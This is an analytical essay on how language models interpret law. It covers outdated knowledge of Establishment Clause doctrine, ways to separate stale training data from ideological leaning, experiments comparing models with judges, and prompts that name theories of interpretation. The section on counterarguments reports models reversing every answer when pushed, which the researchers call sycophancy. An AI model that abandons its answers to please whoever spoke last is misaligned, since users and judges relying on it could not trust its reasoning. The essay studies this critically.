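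The hallmarks do not settle the matter either. The law professor Michael Helfand, quoted in Reason (2026), argues that the historical record counts against the Texas law because it shows that a government violates the clause when it tries to manipulate citizens' religious preferences. A model that finds the posters unconstitutional under the history test may be wrong about the law in Texas, but it is applying the current test rather than the one from 1980.

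Some Establishment Clause questions do not call for the history test. In *Catholic Charities Bureau v. Wisconsin* (2025), the Court considered a state tax exemption that depended on whether a religious charity preached to the people it served or limited its help to members of its own faith. The justices unanimously held that the state was preferring some denominations over others. They applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that its law is closely fitted to a compelling interest, and the majority opinion did not cite *Kennedy*. A model that has learned that the history test replaced every other Establishment Clause test in 2022 would get this case wrong by applying the new rule too broadly.

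### The classroom cases in late 2026

On 17 August 2026, the Texas families asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, and the state filed its opposition on 10 November (U.S. Supreme Court, *Docket for 26-257*, 2026). The Court had not ruled on the request by late November, when Schneider (2026) reported in *Supreme Court likely to wait until next year to decide* that it would probably decide in 2027 whether to take the case.

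The parties may have changed positions by then. Texas voters elected a new attorney general, Nathan Johnson, who takes office in January and has said that he will not defend the law. In the state's brief, the outgoing attorney general gave this as a reason for the Court not to hear the case, since it might have to decide major constitutional questions without a proper defence from the officials who enforce the law. *Texas' new attorney general won't defend the Ten Commandments-in-Classrooms law* (Mehta, 2026), an article in an advocacy newsletter, quotes the brief.

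The Fifth Circuit lifted an injunction against a similar Louisiana law in February, and Louisiana history teacher Chris Dier brought his own challenge to the Supreme Court in August (Juhasz, 2026, *Teacher asks U.S. Supreme Court to rule on Louisiana’s Ten Commandments law*). Arkansas's appeal is before the Eighth Circuit. Alabama has also passed a similar law (Associated Press, 2026, *Supreme Court asked to review Texas law requiring the Ten Commandments*). If the justices refuse to hear the Texas case, the Fifth Circuit's ruling will stay in force in its three states, but the refusal would not mean that they agree with it.

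An answer key written in December 2026 therefore cannot give a single answer to the question "May a public school be required to display the Ten Commandments?" The answer is yes for now in Texas, while in Arkansas a trial court has said no and an appeal is pending. A good answer to a user who names no state would mention *Stone*, the conflict between the courts and the pending petition. The claim that the Supreme Court overruled *Stone* in 2022 is wrong in every state. An unqualified claim that *Stone* makes all such laws unconstitutional is overconfident, but at least one federal judge holds that view, so a researcher should not count it as an outdated-law error.

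### What the existing studies of models and religion measure

Some 2026 research concerns models and religion, but none of it fills this gap. The AllFaith studies measure models' attitudes to religion, not their knowledge of law. A model could be favourable to every faith and still say that courts apply *Lemon* instead of *Kennedy*. Another study, which compares model opinions with those of the public and the justices, includes survey questions on religious gatherings, but these measure opinions of an outcome rather than knowledge of doctrine.

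Simon's 2026 study is closer to legal interpretation. It compares AI output on the word "religion" with evidence of how people use the word in a corpus, a large collection of texts. Textualists and many originalists care about such evidence, and a lawyer might ask a chatbot instead of searching a corpus. Agreement between the AI output and the corpus would support using a model as a rough guide to usage. It would not show that the model describes the law correctly, because the courts' disagreement about classroom posters is not about whether the Ten Commandments are religious.

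### How an outdated model comes to look like a separationist

Commentators describe two broad views of the Establishment Clause. Separationists want a strict division between church and state, and accommodationists want the government to make room for religion. The Congressional Research Service reports that Supreme Court opinions have moved over the past few decades towards allowing more government support for religion. Besides abandoning *Lemon*, the Court has held in a series of cases since 2017 that a government can violate the Free Exercise Clause by excluding religious organisations from public benefits. In some situations, a state that funds other private schools must now fund religious schools too, when previously it was unclear whether it could.

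A model with no ideological leaning whose training data ends in 2016 would describe limits on public money for religious schools that the Court has since loosened. In the praying coach's case, it would apply the endorsement test and decide for the school district. Nearly all its mistakes would favour separation of church and state, so a researcher who counted them would conclude that the model leaned left on religion.

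The confound also works in reverse. A model that leaned towards accommodation regardless of current doctrine would tend to give the answers that the current Court gives, so a benchmark of recent rulings would count its leaning as accuracy. The leaning would be detectable only where the law still limits government support for religion, for instance if the model approved a prayer that a school requires its pupils to recite, which the Court has held unconstitutional since 1962.

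Questions on which the law has not changed can help distinguish outdated information from a separationist leaning. The Court upheld property tax exemptions for churches in 1970 and legislative prayer in 1983, and both rulings stand, so a model with outdated information should still get them right. A model with a separationist leaning might get them wrong, or describe them accurately but add unprompted criticism. For balance, a researcher could add questions about equally old rulings that went against the government, such as the one on school prayer. If the errors still favour separation, missing information is unlikely to be the cause.

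### A worked example

The following test is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. A researcher writes 40 questions on which the law recently moved to the right and 40 on which it moved to the left over the same years. Church-state law cannot supply both groups, so the second has to come mainly from other fields. The model answers from memory and gets 10 of the first group wrong (25%) and 4 of the second (10%), a gap of 15 percentage points.

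A gap of that size sounds like a leaning to the left, or at least like a problem. But a model with equal error rates could produce a sizeable gap by luck, just as a fair coin can land on heads seven times out of ten. The usual way to allow for this is to work out a 95% margin of error for the gap:

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 40 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 40) ≈ 0.16

The margin is about 16 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a gap of 31 points to a gap of 1 point in the other direction. The result is inconclusive, not evidence that the model is balanced, because a test this small would miss a true gap of 15 points more than half the time. With 160 questions in each group and the same error rates, the margin would fall to about 8 points, and the gap would be clearly larger than chance would explain.

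At that point the researcher knows that the model makes more errors where the law moved right, but not why. The next step is to ask all the questions again with the current opinions supplied. The table shows the results of the first run and three possible results of the second.

| Run, with 160 questions in each group | Wrong where law moved right | Wrong where law moved left | Gap (points) | 95% margin (points) |
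|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 40 | 16 | 15 | 8 |
| With opinions: gap disappears | 8 | 7 | under 1 | 5 |
| With opinions: gap persists | 36 | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| With opinions: gap shrinks | 16 | 8 | 5 | 6 |

As with the single question about the FTC, a gap that disappears suggests outdated knowledge, while one that persists suggests a leaning. A gap that shrinks to 5 points, with a margin of error of 6, is harder to interpret and may be the most likely result. Part of the original gap came from missing information, and the rest could be a weak leaning or random variation. The researcher would need more than 400 questions in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true 5-point gap.

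A gap that persists when the model has the full opinions could reflect poor reading if the opinions on one side are longer or harder to follow. Zhang and colleagues found that even the best models sometimes failed to confirm an overruling with the full opinion in front of them, and models are likely to misread *Kennedy* because it announces one method and mostly uses another. The researcher can check for this by first asking the model what each opinion held, then counting only the questions where it got the holdings right. A gap that disappears shows only that the model will state the law when given it, since models tend to follow whatever text they receive, as Molfetta and colleagues showed with altered EU legislation. The same model could still favour one theory on questions that the courts have left open.

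Finding enough questions is the harder problem. The Supreme Court does not change doctrine 160 times in a few years, let alone 160 times in each direction, so many questions would have to come from the same few rulings. A model whose training data lacks *Kennedy* will probably get every question about it wrong, and 20 such errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20. Suppose each group's 160 questions cover eight rulings, with 20 questions on each, and errors on the same ruling are moderately correlated (a correlation of 0.2). By the standard correction, the 160 questions are then worth about 33 independent ones, and the margin rises back to roughly 18 points. Writing more questions about *Kennedy* would barely help. The researcher needs more changes in the law to draw on, perhaps from state supreme court rulings or amended statutes.

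The Supreme Court has had a conservative majority throughout this period, so many of the changes that liberals welcomed came from less famous courts, and a model will have seen less text about them. It may get them wrong because they are obscure, which would raise the error rate in the second group and hide part of the gap. The researcher should therefore match the rulings by how much people have written about them as well as by date.

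### Why outcome and method need separate codes

All of this assumes that a researcher can say which way the law moved. *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) shows why a single label for that direction is not enough. A Louisiana jury convicted Evangelisto Ramos of murder by ten votes to two, which state law then allowed. The Supreme Court held that the Sixth Amendment requires a unanimous verdict to convict someone of a serious crime in state court, and it rejected a 1972 decision that had let states accept divided verdicts.

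Political scientists would normally code the outcome as liberal because it helped criminal defendants, but the reasoning was largely originalist. Gorsuch, writing for the Court, relied on what trial by jury meant at common law and in the states when they adopted the amendment. The liberal justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer joined the opinion. The liberal Elena Kagan joined most of a dissent by the conservative Samuel Alito, who argued for keeping the old precedent.

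Suppose a model's answer is that a state may still convict on a vote of ten to two. The error looks conservative if judged by outcome, because it favours the prosecution. It also looks like resistance to originalism if judged by method, because it contradicts a ruling based on founding-era history. It may be neither if the model simply learned the 1972 rule. A researcher who recorded only that the model "leaned right on *Ramos*" would lack the information needed to tell these explanations apart.

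Other rulings fill out the combinations:

| Ruling | Who gained | Main basis of the majority's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| *Obergefell* (2015) | Same-sex couples | A developing understanding of liberty and equality |
| *Ramos* (2020) | Criminal defendants | Founding-era history |
| *Kennedy* (2022) | A coach who prayed at work | History, applied through coercion |
| *Catholic Charities* (2025) | A religious charity | Existing precedent on denominational preference |

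If a researcher scored only who won, a consistently originalist model would look liberal on *Ramos* and conservative on *Kennedy*, and so appear to have no leaning overall. A model that politically favours religious claimants would side with the winners in both *Kennedy* and *Catholic Charities*, whatever the reasoning. It is difficult to distinguish this model from the originalist one using church-state questions alone, because the historical argument has so often favoured religious claimants since 2022. Researchers can separate the two with cases like *Ramos*, where the historical argument helps a party that conservatives are not usually thought to favour.

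## Rules or sympathy: models given the same cases as human judges

Several experiments give the model a whole case file, with the facts, the briefs and the governing law, so that missing knowledge can't explain its decisions. The researchers then change something that should make no legal difference, such as how likeable a party is, and compare the model's decisions with those of judges who read the same file. These experiments test for formalism but provide much less evidence about which theory of interpretation a model favours.

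### A war-crimes appeal with two defendants

The first case file came from the prosecution of Momčilo Perišić, the most senior officer in the Yugoslav army. He supplied the Bosnian Serb forces, who attacked Muslim civilians, and an international tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting their crimes. Its appeals chamber reversed the conviction in 2013 because prosecutors had not shown that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes. The tribunal's judges have disagreed about whether its statute requires this.

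In an experiment based on the case and published in 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an hour to decide the appeal. Each judge read about one of two fictional defendants. Ante Horvat regretted the violence and helped lead a reconciliation commission after the war, while Borislav Vuković ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Each judge also received one of two real precedents. A 2014 decision favoured upholding the conviction because it held that specific direction was unnecessary, while a 2004 decision required specific direction and so favoured reversal. Spamann and Klöhn later repeated the experiment with 91 law students.

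In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o each of the four versions of the case 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups reported in the paper.

| Defendant | Precedent favours | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
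| Sympathetic | Reversal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a formalist, like the students, and that the judges are closer to legal realists. Most of the contrast between GPT-4o and the judges comes from the first row of the table. In the other three versions, they differed by 16 percentage points or less, and with 31 judges in total, each version had only about eight. Three judges also voted to reverse after writing reasons that supported upholding the conviction. Based on the rates in the table, only about eight judges voted to reverse, so these apparent mistakes could account for a good part of the judges' sympathy.

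GPT-4o was also not a consistent formalist. It upheld about three-quarters of the convictions even when the precedent favoured reversal, compared with about 60% for the students. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, since appeals courts uphold most decisions and the training text would reflect that. The precedents in the experiment were persuasive rather than binding, so upholding the conviction was not an error. Posner and Saran also acknowledge that sympathy may have been legally relevant, because a judge could treat remorse as evidence about the defendant's state of mind during the war.

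No explanation from any group mentioned sympathy, so the written reasons would not have revealed the judges' sympathy. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations and never discussed policy. The students discussed policy in 63% of theirs, far more often than the judges did, but their votes followed precedent much more closely than the judges' votes. The students would have seemed the least formalist of the three groups if classified by their stated reasons alone.

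Posner and Saran reran the experiment on six other models. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, as did GPT-4.1 at one of two randomness settings, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one setting. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the subtle cues because it had to work from summaries of the longest documents, but they also report that the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. Gemini 3 Pro showed no sympathy effect. Its rates differed from the judges' by about 60 points on average and from the students' by 33. These are roughly the differences a model would show if it followed the precedent in every run, which would make Gemini 3 Pro more formalist than the students.

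### Attempts to prompt GPT-4o out of formalism

In the original working paper of *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) reported "no success" in prompting GPT-4o to act more like the judges. When they asked it how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version of the case. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, its responses often mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. Its overall rates moved slightly closer to the judges', but only because the precedent no longer affected its decisions.

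Another attempt used Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949), a fictional case in which cavers appeal their murder convictions for killing and eating a companion while trapped. Its five judges each follow a different legal philosophy. Given the article, GPT-4o predicted how each judge would decide Horvat's appeal in the version where precedent favoured conviction. It predicted two votes to uphold, two to reverse and one abstention. Posner and Saran then asked it to decide the appeal itself under each philosophy, and it upheld the conviction every time. Its legal realist decision did so on the grounds that the precedent served accountability and suited the realities of modern war.

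GPT-4o could describe how a judge's philosophy might change the result, but its own decision stayed the same. A test that instructs a model to "answer as an originalist" may therefore change the model's explanation without changing its decision. The realist opinion may not have been wrong, however, since a realist who cared about holding commanders to account could sincerely vote to uphold. Posner and Saran also tried the philosophies on only one version of the case.

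Only one prompt produced a sympathy effect. When asked to assess the trial court as a legal scholar, GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than it had with the original prompt, but it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic. Posner and Saran describe this as moving closer to the judges in a critical way. The judges leaned the other way, so the working paper's "no success" seems the better description. Asking GPT-4o to imagine itself as a subject in a social science experiment gave similar results to the original prompt.

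### A car accident under a rule and under a standard

For their second study in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used a dispute more routine for an American judge than an international war-crimes appeal. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had already given the case to 61 federal judges. In it, Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a car driven by her friend Gary Rodgers, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. The judge must decide whether to apply Kansas law, which caps such damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which has no cap.

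In half the versions, the accident happens in Kansas and both friends live in Nebraska, and in the other half the states are reversed. The court hearing the case is in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule that the court applies the law of the place where the accident happened, so one fact settles the question. South Dakota has a standard that the court applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the accident and the parties, so a judge has to weigh several facts. Klerman and Spamann treated the friends' shared home state as the correct answer in South Dakota because South Dakota's highest court had chosen the home state in both of its cases in the file. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic.

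GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs, 25 for each of the eight versions. The judges chose it 52% of the time, in 10 of 13 Wyoming cases but only 22 of 48 South Dakota cases. Sympathy had no clear effect on either GPT-5 or the judges.

Some judges seem to have avoided the cap. The expected law called for it in 46% of the judges' cases, but they applied it in only 31%. Two Wyoming judges who should have applied Kansas law invoked a public policy exception instead. Others made a mistake. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who departed from the expected answer, 14 looked at where the friends lived at the time of the trial, after Rodgers had moved, instead of at the time of the accident.

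### Why a perfect score does not settle who judged better

Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one correct answer. The materials in the file let a court weigh other connections, such as where the injury and treatment took place, and perhaps which state has the better law. If they are right, some of the 26 judges were using discretion that the law gave them. The judges who got the date wrong made an error in their reasoning, but even they may have reached a permissible result. The clearest comparison is therefore Wyoming, where GPT-5 was right every time and the judges were right in 10 cases out of 13. With so few judges, that gap is much weaker evidence than 100% against 52%.

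The same doubt applies to GPT-5's consistency in South Dakota, where it chose the shared home state in all 100 runs. A good judge would do the same if the two precedents had turned the standard into a rule, but otherwise GPT-5 was treating an open question as settled. GPT-4.1 also scored 100% in South Dakota, but it scored 0% in Wyoming because it chose the home state regardless of the doctrine. In a test set only in South Dakota, this habit would have looked like perfect formalism.

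Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, and the other models scored between 50% and 92%. GPT-4o scored 90%, with all its errors in South Dakota. A third of its wrong opinions cited Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason for choosing Nebraska law. So at least one model has departed from the expected law in the same direction as the judges when a standard gave it discretion.

In the first study, Posner and Saran also argue against preferring the model on the ground that it decided like a student. Unless students are better judges than professionals, they say, GPT-4o must be worse than the professionals. This argument is weak because experience could make judges better at most parts of the job and still make them more willing to bend the law for someone they like. The argument would support the conclusion only if experience improved the particular behaviour on which the groups differed, which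 formalists and realists dispute. A realist would say that a judge who avoids an unjust cap keeps the law tolerable, while a formalist would answer that the legislature enacted the cap and the judge has no authority to repeal it. Posner and Saran accept that no objective standard shows whose decisions were better.

The perfect score does not show that GPT-5 can state current law correctly either. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment, but the file presents the cap as valid. When Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the file and asked whether Kansas has a cap, it answered yes. That answer is appropriate in an experiment about applying supplied law, but would be an outdated-law error in a test of current doctrine.

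### Instructions to follow the law or to do justice

A larger study suggests that formalism in models such as GPT-4o, which did not respond to sympathy, depends on the instruction and is not a fixed trait. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments collected about 50,000 decisions on short case descriptions in which a legal rule and a just outcome could conflict.

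The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice, whereas humans balanced the two. The models also varied much less from one decision to the next than humans did, and asking them for reasons or giving them precedents had little effect. Telling them to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than humans.

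These results support the finding that models asked to apply the law do so strictly. They also suggest that the role in the prompt produces much of the formalism, since the same models abandoned the rules when told to. Posner and Saran's prompts cast GPT-4o as an appeals judge and GPT-5 as a federal district judge, and both models may have treated that as an instruction to follow the law. The instruction to decide as a realist may have failed because it named a school of thought, whereas Katz and Zamir told the models directly what to base the decision on. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by giving both kinds of instruction on the same case.

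### Past cases and close calls

A formalist who follows past decisions needs to know which ones count and what they decided. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how past cases affect seven models when a written policy leaves the answer uncertain. It uses refund, warranty and claim requests rather than lawsuits. In one request, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not work but excludes minor inconveniences.

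DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved one request in three of six runs. The researchers then added records of three similar past requests whose facts called for denial, such as a guest who had left the tap running for an hour. DeepSeek approved the new request in none of six runs when the records showed that the company had denied the past requests, and in all six when the same records showed that it had approved them. Across 65 close calls, changing the recorded outcomes from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. An instruction to decide only from the written criteria and the facts reduced the effect to 29 points.

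The written policy was the authority here, so a strict formalist would have ignored the recorded outcomes. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed those outcomes, though less strongly than DeepSeek. The largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not. In a legal research tool, where past decisions do have authority, the same tendency could look like respect for precedent even when the retrieved case was wrong or no longer good law.

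The facts of the past cases also mattered, even without recorded outcomes. All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after reading about past requests that deserved approval than after reading about ones that deserved denial, by 13 to 41 points. For example, someone with ten minutes of hot water has a weak complaint compared with a guest who has no running water. The models may have been distinguishing the earlier cases, as a lawyer might, or showing a simple contrast effect, in which strong cases make any other case look weaker. The study could not separate these explanations. Either way, a model's answer to a close question can depend on which cases the search returns, so GPT-5 may be less consistently formalist than its results on the car accident suggested.

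### Formalism and the theories of interpretation

Originalists and living constitutionalists disagree about what constitutional provisions mean, but both think judges should apply a clear rule, so both would apply Wyoming's rule to a crash in Kansas. A model's perfect score on the accident case is therefore weak evidence of how it would interpret "liberty" or "unreasonable searches" where no precedent settles the question. Experiments with constitutional cases come closer to testing this, and models also favor existing precedent in those experiments.

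The war-crimes appeal involves interpreting a statute, but as designed it cannot show whether a judge is a textualist. One student who upheld the conviction relied partly on the statute's plain language. A textualist who agreed with that reading might uphold the conviction even against the 2004 precedent. GPT-4o's many votes to uphold in the version where that precedent favours reversal could therefore reflect either a textual reading or a habit of affirming. To separate the two, a researcher would need a second case in which the text favours reversal and the precedent favours conviction.

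### Must a textualist accept an AI judge?

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, a 2025 article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, Kieffaber argues that textualists should welcome a formalist machine. He imagines a new democracy in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can ask Judge.AI whether an action is legal before they take it, and it will rule the same way if they are prosecuted. Judge.AI reads words with perfect accuracy, and the country needs no case law, lawyers or human judges.

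Kieffaber's first premise is that predictability is the only real aim of textualism. Textualists also appeal to democracy and legitimacy, but he thinks these reduce to predictability, and he quotes Scalia on the need for people to know what the law requires. His second premise is that Judge.AI would be more predictable than any existing legal system. He concludes that a textualist who rejects Judge.AI must be relying on some moral view about good outcomes, which textualism is supposed to exclude. He limits the claim to textualism and leaves originalism aside where the two can be separated.

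The first premise seems too strong. Suppose a government published a table that assigned an outcome to every possible action at random. Rulings based on the table would be perfectly predictable, but no textualist would accept them, because they would not follow from the words the legislature enacted. Fidelity to the text must therefore matter for its own sake. Kieffaber avoids this problem in his example by stipulating that Judge.AI reads accurately, but in doing so he concedes that predictability is not enough.

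The second premise assumes that the words of a law always determine an answer. Eric Alston and William Lehr deny this in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026). They argue that judgment cannot be reduced to computation when rules rest on contested values. Some cases are too novel for existing law, and in others the facts are settled but do not show whether the legal standard is met. If a legislature enacted South Dakota's "most significant relationship" standard, Judge.AI could still give the same answer every time, as GPT-5 did, but that predictability would come from the model's tendencies rather than the text of the law.

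Current models are also less reliable than stipulated in some tests. According to Posner and Saran, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme found that some models answered up to half of a set of legal disputes inconsistently, even with randomness set to zero. Those models are older than GPT-5. Its 200 consistent decisions suggest that newer models are more consistent, at least on straightforward questions. Retrieved cases would not influence Judge.AI, which has no case law, but they would influence a system built for American courts.

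Other critics object to AI judges on principle. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a machine that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would be undesirable, because its predictions would come from correlations in legal texts. Nathalie Smuha, in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI*, 2026), points out that trying to improve judging with AI presupposes an ideal of good judging. Kieffaber dismisses moral objections as outside the textualist's concern, but Smuha's point applies to him too, since ranking predictability above everything else is itself a view of good judging.

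Posner raised more practical objections in an April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, and courts belong to a complex structure of institutions that a machine would struggle to replace. Kieffaber answers institutional objections by arguing that features such as the separation of powers exist to limit human error, so a country with Judge.AI could do without them. That is doubtful while humans still build Judge.AI. Whoever trained and updated it could change the outcome of cases without the legislature changing the law, and the separation of powers exists partly to prevent that.

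## Abortion and affirmative action decided under different instructions

Kieffaber's imaginary Judge.AI applies statutes. The Constitution would be harder for such a machine to apply, because its most disputed phrases are old and vague and it is very difficult to amend. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) asked two language models to decide two of the most divisive constitutional questions of recent years, abortion and affirmative action, and varied the theory of interpretation named in the prompt.

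### The cases and the instructions

Coan and Surden told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to act as a Supreme Court justice and write a three-page opinion based on "the state of the law as of June 1, 2022". The question from *Dobbs* was whether all bans on elective abortion before viability are unconstitutional. The question from *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) was whether the Court should overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), which allowed race-conscious admissions, and hold that universities cannot use race as a factor in admissions. *Grutter* and the abortion precedents were still good law on June 1, 2022. The Court decided *Dobbs* 23 days later and rejected race-conscious admissions in the Harvard case the following year.

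The prompt came in four versions. One named no method of interpretation, so it elicited each model's default answer. Another specified a liberal living constitutionalism like that of Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall. A third, originalist version described the justice only as committed to original public meaning. The fourth added that this meaning is often indeterminate, and that it counts as determinate only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognised it. Any other question falls into a "construction zone", where the justice may consider precedent, the competence of courts, constitutional structure, prudence and moral reasoning.

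GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave the same answer to every question under every instruction.

| Instruction | Abortion precedents | *Grutter* |
|---|---|---|
| No method named | Kept | Kept |
| Living constitutionalism | Kept | Kept |
| Spare originalism | Overruled | Overruled |
| Fuller originalism | Kept | Overruled in the results table, kept in the discussion |

Coan and Surden report the last result in two incompatible ways. In their table of answers, both models vote to overrule *Grutter* under the fuller originalism. In their discussion, the models find the original meaning indeterminate on both questions and keep both precedents. If the table is right, the wording of the questions may partly explain the result. The abortion question mentions no precedent, while the affirmative action question asks whether to overrule *Grutter*.

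The abortion answers show that "originalism" is an incomplete instruction. Both prompts specified original public meaning, but they produced opposite results. The fuller prompt's wording partly determined its result, since it stated that the original meaning is often unclear and listed precedent first among the things to consider next. The 75% threshold was also a choice. Coan and Surden took the idea from Solum, who suggests that the right figure is between 60% and 90%.

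### Whether the models applied originalism

In Posner and Saran's war-crimes appeal, GPT-4o upheld the conviction under every judicial philosophy it was told to adopt. In the abortion and affirmative action cases, naming a philosophy changed the result. The difference may come from the cases themselves. Self-described originalists have argued for decades that *Roe* was wrong, so the training text links "originalist" with that conclusion, but it has no similar link between a philosophy and the fate of a fictional Yugoslav officer. A model could therefore give the expected originalist answer on abortion by association, without considering what anyone understood the Fourteenth Amendment to mean in 1868.

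The affirmative action answers support the same conclusion. Coan and Surden report a fairly strong consensus among academics that the Fourteenth Amendment, as the public first understood it, permits affirmative action. Both models found it unconstitutional when told to be originalists. Coan and Surden suggest that the models had learned a correlation between originalism and political conservatism, though they say they cannot be sure and that the models' own explanations would not settle the question. Justice Clarence Thomas, among others, rejects the academic consensus, and he offered an originalist defence of a colour-blind Constitution in the Harvard case. The models' answer was therefore a defensible originalist position, though they may have reached it through the correlation with conservatism rather than through originalist reasoning.

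The results may also reflect memorized rulings. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, so its training text probably included both decisions, whatever date the prompt gave. An originalist opinion that overrules *Roe* could be a paraphrase of *Dobbs*. The living-constitutionalist prompt has a similar weakness, because Brennan and Marshall joined the majority in *Roe* and a model could repeat their votes. A provision on which the rival camps have no well-known positions would better test whether a model can apply a theory.

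### Reversals under counterargument

Coan and Surden then presented each model with standard arguments against its answer and asked it to "rewrite your decision". For example, they countered the living-constitutionalist answer on abortion by writing that the Constitution never mentions abortion, that the "undue burden" test had confused lower courts, and that laws against abortion were widespread when the country adopted the Fourteenth Amendment. Both models reversed all eight of their answers.

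Coan and Surden attribute the reversals to sycophancy and consider them the simulation's most worrying result. If a model agrees with whoever spoke last, a judge has no obvious reason to prefer either its first opinion or its second.

Sixteen reversals out of sixteen are weaker evidence of sycophancy than they look. A model could read "rewrite your decision" as a request for a different decision. Coan and Surden report no control in which they asked a model to reconsider without new arguments, or gave it arguments for the answer it already held. Some of the counterarguments were also legally relevant. The Supreme Court considers confusion in the lower courts, later decisions that weaken a precedent and the extent of people's reliance on it when deciding whether to overrule, so a conscientious justice might have changed sides too.

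The pattern across instructions is harder to excuse. The models abandoned their originalist answers as readily as their liberal ones, so they cannot simply have been following better arguments on one side. A living constitutionalist should also give little weight to the abortion laws of the 1860s.

More recent models differ in how far they defer to the user. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) gave six models 220 contested questions, most of them not about law, and told them which side the user favoured. When the user wanted a case for one side, all six argued strongly for whichever side was requested and showed almost no trace of their own position. When the user wanted advice, all six moved towards their own position, but by very different amounts. On public policy, some complied with the user almost completely, while others kept to their own position or abstained. An instruction to rewrite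 a judicial opinion after reading one side's arguments is arguably closer to a request for advocacy than for advice, which would make reversals more likely.

Coan and Surden call the simulation an illustration and "not a robust experiment". They write that a robust version would give the models both parties' briefs, run hundreds or thousands of queries at different randomness settings, and test many wordings of each prompt. They defend the simple design as similar to what a curious judge without technical training might do.

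### Choices that the user does not see

Even when a user names no theory of interpretation, a model's answer depends on one. Coan and Surden illustrate this with the Third Amendment, which says that no soldier shall "in time of peace be quartered in any house" without the owner's consent. They asked whether the amendment bars the governor of Colorado from moving into someone's house without permission. GPT-4o answered no, because a governor is not a soldier, and added that other laws would probably prevent the move. Claude 3 Opus answered yes, because the amendment protects private homes from any agent of the government.

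On Coan and Surden's reading, GPT-4o followed the literal text and Claude followed the purpose. Neither model's output indicated that there was a choice to make. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a similar concern about federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom's use of ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping". Judges ordinarily compare several definitions and justify their choice.

The apparent purposivist leaning in Claude's answer may be a plain error about case law. Claude said that the amendment "has been interpreted to apply to any agent of the government", and did not argue for a broad reading of "soldier". Its statement is at best an exaggeration, since a federal trial court in Nevada held in 2015 that city police officers are not soldiers under the amendment. The example also rests on a single answer from each model, and either might have answered differently on another try.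 When Coan and Surden asked ChatGPT for various perspectives instead of a ruling, it set out textualist, originalist, structural, privacy and federalism readings, so the single confident answer was partly due to how the question was asked.

Coan and Surden derive a "law of conservation of judgment" from such cases. Hard constitutional cases require value judgements, and a judge who hands a case to a model only moves those judgements elsewhere, for example into the choice of model, the wording of the prompt or the computations behind the answer. A judge could use the fuller originalism prompt and announce that a machine had applied the original meaning, but someone first had to choose the figure of 75% and allow moral reasoning in the construction zone.

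Coan and Surden admit that the comparison with physics is rough, because nobody can measure how much judgement a decision contains. They argue persuasively that hard cases always require some judgement, but it doesn't follow that the amount stays the same. They accept that some rules, such as age limits and filing deadlines, leave a judge little discretion.

If a court published one prompt and used it in every case, its judges would make their value choices once, in public, before they knew which parties would benefit. A formalist could reasonably count that as progress. But the judges would still have to agree on the prompt, and originalists and living constitutionalists would disagree about it for the same reasons they disagree now. Coan and Surden expect models to be most useful for modest tasks such as research and editing, and in busy lower courts. They do not conclude, as some critics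 do, that models should stay out of legal interpretation.

### What the default answer reveals

When the instructions named no method, both models kept both precedents. This could reflect deference to precedent or a liberal leaning, since liberals generally supported both. The two explanations predict the same answers on the stipulated date, but a month later, after *Dobbs*, they would have predicted opposite answers on abortion.

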